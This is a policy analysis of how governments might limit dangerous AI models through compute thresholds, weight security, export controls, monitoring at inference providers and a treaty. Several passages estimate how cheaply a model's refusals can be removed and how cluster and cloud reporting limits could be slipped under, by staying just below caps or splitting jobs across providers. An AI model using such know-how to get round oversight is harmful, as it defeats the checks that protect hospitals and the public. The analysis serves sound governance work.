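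The EU partly addresses this with a lower tier. The Commission generally treats a model that can produce language as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, about what one eight-GPU server can do in a year. Providers of these models have lighter duties, including technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. This gives the Commission a wider group of models to consider for designation. But models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty unless they already count as a systemic risk, so the Commission may know the least about these models, which are also the easiest to copy.

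### What the critics say

Supporters of thresholds have listed ways around them. Pistillo has also written with Pablo Villalobos about techniques that make a model more capable than its counted compute suggests, such as building on existing models, distillation and using more compute at inference. They broadly worry that a developer could stay under a threshold without losing much performance. GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer can do this without trying to evade the rules. Its training compute was far below the thresholds in American state laws, and nothing indicates that Z.ai chose that amount with those laws in mind.

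Caputo (2025) makes a broader objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Regulators designed these laws when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, which were predictable and which only a few companies could afford. If progress comes from reasoning and other methods instead, more companies can reach the frontier, and regulators can no longer rely on knowing who they are. Caputo doubted that the EU's threshold would capture the capabilities of reasoning models unless the Commission interpreted "cumulative" compute very broadly. The guidelines, published later that year, partly did so. They include private synthetic data and all training that changes the weights, but not the inference that users pay for.

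A fixed threshold also becomes wrong in two opposite ways as time passes. As developers spend more, ordinary models start to cross it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. At the same time, better methods let smaller runs reach capabilities that once needed large ones. The time it takes for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today to need only 10^25 depends on the estimate of progress:

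- 25 months if the requirement falls threefold a year
- 15 months if it falls sixfold
- 10 months if it falls 16-fold
- 7 months if it falls 60-fold

Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. This would spare companies whose models are no longer remarkable, but it would also leave GLM-5.3, which may now be just above or just below the threshold, far below it. Lowering the threshold would cover more models like GLM-5.3, but also more unremarkable ones. No single threshold can track both the most advanced models and a fixed level of danger, because the compute needed to train the most advanced models is rising while the compute needed to reach a given level of danger is falling.

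The laws allow for changes. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations, and the legislature may take longer to act on them than the seven months in the fastest estimate. The European Commission can adjust its threshold or add benchmarks. A federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models gave no number and, as Crowell & Moring report, left the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

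Ansari raises the more basic problem that the figures come from the developers. Neither the EU nor the revoked American order set up an independent technical way to check that a developer had reported all its training runs or calculated the compute correctly. An outsider can roughly check the figure for an open-weight model from its published size and training text. For a closed model, a regulator would need power bills, cloud records or access to the developer's logs. False reporting is probably not a serious problem with large companies that have a lot to lose, but it would be under a treaty between rival governments.

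### Four possible worlds

How much a rule on clusters achieves depends on how much hardware is needed to create a dangerous model and how much is needed to run it. These two amounts vary independently. Suppose a model can shut down hospital networks, and a government inspects every cluster of more than 1,000 data-centre GPUs and can stop anything happening there. The table gives four invented pairs of hardware requirements.

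| GPUs to create the model | GPUs to run one attack | What the inspections achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5,000 | They can stop both the training and the attack |
| 30,000 | 8 | They can stop the training, but not an attack with a copy |
| 8 | 5,000 | They can stop the attack, but not the training |
| 8 | 8 | They can stop neither |

If creating a dangerous model and running it both take thousands of GPUs, inspectors have two chances to detect it. Anyone who steals the weights still needs a large cluster to run them, and inspectors already watch those clusters. Leaked weights would be a problem mainly because other governments could use them.

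If creating a dangerous model takes 30,000 GPUs and running it takes eight, the inspections protect hospitals only as long as every developer with a large cluster is inspected, stops when told to and keeps its weights secure. If the weights are published or stolen even once, that protection ends permanently. The rule is still worth having, because it can delay the first dangerous model and lets the government see which data centres need the best security.

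If the model takes almost no compute to train but 5,000 GPUs to run, a law that counts only training compute would miss the attack. This is the extreme form of Ord's objection to thresholds. An inspector who asks what a cluster is being used for could still discover the attack.

If eight GPUs are enough both to train and to run this model, cluster rules do nothing about it. A government could lower its limit far enough to catch the model, but it would then have to inspect ordinary offices and university departments. The rules may still be useful against other models.

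Current evidence on general-purpose models with strong hacking skills best fits the second row. Pre-training GLM-5 takes about 2,200 GPUs running for three months, while one eight-GPU server can run the finished model. Even in this case, the limit of 1,000 GPUs would leave a gap, because a developer could stay just under it and finish in six and a half months. A better rule would also account for how long a cluster runs.

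Some cases already fit the other rows of the table better. Specialised biology models such as AlphaFold take little hardware to train, though turning their output into a weapon also takes laboratory work, which chip rules don't affect. An operation that needed 100,000 agents at once would take a large cluster to run. The most severe abilities of GPT-6 Astra might also require a large cluster, but OpenAI has not published how much hardware the model uses. No known attack by a single copy of a model needs close to 5,000 GPUs, but public tests have covered only tasks that models can finish within about 100 million tokens.

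The evidence also suggests that as the compute needed to create a capability falls, the capability moves from the second row towards the last, where cluster rules no longer help. At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to create today would reach the last row in just under four years. Publishing model weights can end the rules' protection much sooner, within four to seven months if open-weight models keep up their recent pace.

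## Proposals that also cover running and changing models

Governments could make that protection last longer by also acting before the weights leave the developer, at national borders, at companies that run models for customers, and through a treaty.

### Before the weights leave

A rule could require a developer to reach one of RAND's five security levels before it trains a model likely to be dangerous. The weights need protection during training because the software saves unfinished copies throughout, and a late copy can be nearly as useful to a thief as the final one. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next leading model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had caused the delay.

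Such a rule burdens only the few companies that train leading models, not ordinary computer users. But it only makes theft harder, so a new capability stops being scarce once someone publishes an equally capable model.

Testing models before release would cover developers who intend to give the weights away. In the United States these tests are voluntary. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished its testing framework by early August but had still not published it in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say which companies took part.

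Amodei wants the tests to be compulsory. In July he set out Anthropic's position that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. On 30 November he published an outline for a law. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out the tests, and the government could in some circumstances block a model's training or use.

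Under the outline, companies would also have to assess the risks of using their models internally, and they might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quotes critics who think this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", while Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist.

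A useful test of an open-weight model has to include versions with the refusals removed and the dangerous skills strengthened, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. Even then, someone may later find a better way to use the model. A national law also does little to constrain a foreign developer that publishes its weights online. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its planned publication, but they had no power to prevent the publication. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too.

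American courts might also object to a licence for publishing weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building constitutional protections for speech into any licensing system.

### The dispute over publishing weights

In July 2026 there were reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, had signed it by early August.

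The letter argues that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI cheaply, increase competition and protect customers from depending on one supplier. It also argues that open weights improve safety, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because many researchers can look for problems and develop safeguards. According to the letter, closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

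Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he disputed the letter's claims that openness necessarily helps people develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that in biology a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

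The letter compares open models with open-source software, where many people can find and fix a flaw. The comparison is weaker for a model's safeguards, because software users usually want the fixed version, while an attacker who has a model without refusals has no reason to install a safer one. The argument about defence is stronger in cybersecurity, as Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model after its breach suggests, than in biology. A software company can sometimes distribute a fix within days, but vaccinating a population takes longer.

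Both sides oppose a general ban, so they disagree mainly about what should justify restricting a particular model. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei would let the government act on test results. Waiting for demonstrated harm is more reasonable with a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw. By the time a published model has caused harm, thousands of people may have copies. Tech Policy Press takes a middle position, opposing bans but arguing that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

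Both sides also have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and many start-ups build products with free models. Bergen and Mackenzie report in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks* that Anthropic faces growing competition from open models. These interests are a good reason to prefer independent tests to either side's predictions.

### At the border

Export controls cannot recall published weights either. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still help, but only "at the right chokepoints". Recent American policy gives some idea of which ones those are.

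In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that, as Caputo describes it, banned exports of closed model weights to US adversaries and limited how many advanced chips most other countries could import. Just Security notes that the weight controls deliberately excluded open models. The Commerce Department judged that, at the time, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have reduced the number of models it controlled. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

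On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare calls this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model rather than chips. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

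The order took effect immediately because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which users could download and run beyond the reach of any such order. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The order did withhold some capability, because GLM-5.2 was much weaker than the best American models. But less than three months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which came close to the earlier Mythos Preview on some hacking tests.

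Controls on incoming models are harder to apply. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration considered trade restrictions on Moonshot AI and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could stop large cloud companies from offering the models to their customers, but a criminal with a downloaded copy would ignore it. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a ban would apply to a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version improved by an American start-up and hosted in Europe.

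China can intervene before its companies publish their models. In July 2026, Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that the Chinese commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about tighter export controls, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad. By October the government had proposed new controls. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks the government was showing that it could stop the flow of open models without actually stopping it. A ban on future releases would leave existing copies in use, but it could prevent the release of the next GLM or Kimi model.

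Export controls on chips are also much more effective at slowing the training of new models than at stopping someone from running an existing one, because pre-training a model like GLM-5 takes hundreds of times as many GPUs as running it. Amodei wants to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely.

### At large inference providers

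*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models that companies run for their customers, and rates 15 of them as deployable now. This rating means that at least one major provider already uses the basic technology, not that a regulator could rely on the results.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | Already offered by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google |
|---|---|---|
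| Count the tokens in each request | deployable | all three |
| Link requests to an identified account | deployable | all three |
| Filter or block outputs | deployable | all three |
| Suspend a running service | deployable | two |
| Run the model in protected hardware that can prove what it is running | near-term, 2 to 3 years | one, in part |
| Prove cryptographically which model produced an answer | needs research, 5 to 10 years | none |
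| Measure the electricity used by each request | speculative | none |

This kind of monitoring has already caught suspicious use. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have helped create biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could discover the attempts partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

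Ansari also rates how well each measure works against developers, hosting companies, users and people who modify models, each at three levels of ability. No measure is adequate against a government that hosts the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, though account checks and filters outside the model may remain. These ratings are expert judgements. A second rater checked seven of the 20 measures and disagreed about two, by one step each.

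Ansari bases the ratings on large commercial providers and does not separately rate open-weight models on private or consumer hardware, treating them as a limit on the taxonomy's coverage. A regulator could adopt all 15 deployable measures and still be unable to monitor a model running on a home workstation.

Someone who rents a server and installs their own model falls between these cases. The cloud company may not be able to read the requests, but it knows who pays and how many chips they use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

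These checks are much better at detecting training than misuse. If a cloud company reported every customer who used a tenth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, the reporting limit would be about 694,000 GPU-hours at the useful speed assumed earlier. Weakening GLM-5.3's refusals, or generating 100 million tokens with it, takes only about 2,200 GPU-hours. A limit of 2,000 GPU-hours would catch both jobs, but it would also flag every customer who spends about $7,600 on these chips. An attacker could still avoid the limit by dividing the work among several cloud companies. Identity checks would at least help police trace a server after an attack.

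### By treaty

The broadest proposal is a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. They would also register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

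Both compute limits are far stricter than the thresholds in existing laws. The table compares the draft with activities described earlier.

| Activity | What it takes | Relevant limit | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | yes, almost sevenfold |
| The hacking course of 1,000 exercises | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | no |
| Weakening GLM-5.3's refusals | about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | no |
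| Running GLM-5 on eight H200s | as much computing power as eight H100s | 16 H100s | no |

The treaty would therefore stop members from training a new GLM-5, but someone who already had a copy could run it on a server half the size of the registration limit. Two such servers would reach the limit without exceeding it, and under ideal conditions they could run 512 copies of GLM-5 at once at short context lengths.

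Lowering the cluster limit would not easily solve this, because the limit is based on computing power, not memory. As the limit was lowered, it would apply to an RTX 5090, which cannot hold GLM-5 in memory, before it applied to the 512 GB workstation, which does less arithmetic per second but can run the model.

The treaty would also restrict research, because otherwise its compute limit would have to keep falling as training methods improved. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can check what researchers discover and discuss. Restricting whole areas of computer science would also interfere with harmless work, since a method that reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model usually does the same for a medical one.

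Rival governments would also want proof that everyone was complying. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least developed. One design puts thousands of small security circuits on each AI chip. They count down a usage allowance as the chip works, and the owner needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. The paper recommends hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can resist every attack by a government.

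Unlike the other measures, such a meter could work even inside a privately owned server. But chips already sold do not have one, and counting operations does not show what they are for. One H200 can do the arithmetic for a 100-million-token job in under six hours at the useful speed assumed earlier, so an allowance small enough to prevent the job would also interrupt ordinary users after less than a day's work.

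### The private copy

Oversight of running models therefore works best when an attacker needs a lot of computation or uses someone else's machines. It could detect an operation with 100,000 agents, but it would probably miss a single copy on a private server.

How much this matters depends on the crime. A mass disinformation campaign needs many accounts on public websites, which can expose it even if the model runs privately. A targeted network intrusion may need only one copy of the model. At its ideal speed, the eight-GPU server could complete about 300 jobs of 100 million tokens each in a year, one after another, which is plenty for an extortion gang. Someone seeking advice on a biological weapon might need only a few thousand tokens, too few to stand out under any limit on volume.

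Finding these users would require access to private computers all over the world. If only one in a hundred of GLM-5.3's 410,074 monthly downloads went to a new machine that could run it, inspectors would have about 4,100 more machines to find each month. They could not rely on searching for the original file, because quantization or a little fine-tuning changes it. They would need software that monitors what each computer does. Along with any misuse, that software would expose the medical records, business plans and private messages of owners, most of whom would be doing nothing wrong.

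Monitoring at commercial providers also reduces privacy. Ansari reports that OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but lets approved customers opt out of data retention. A law requiring complete logs would take that option away from hospitals and law firms. Some of them might switch to open-weight models on their own servers, where the provider's safeguards would no longer apply.

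For most capabilities, the loss of privacy and ordinary freedom from searching private computers would far outweigh the benefit, particularly since determined attackers could keep their machines offline. The benefit might outweigh the loss for a model that could help one person kill millions, but finding every copy would be no easier. The case for controlling such a model before publication is therefore much stronger, even if this somewhat hinders open research.

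Governments can also invest in making attacks harder to carry out. Anthropic (2026) devotes half of its June policy framework to such investment, against both biological and cyber attacks. A hospital that has fixed a software flaw is protected from attacks on that flaw wherever the attacker's model runs.
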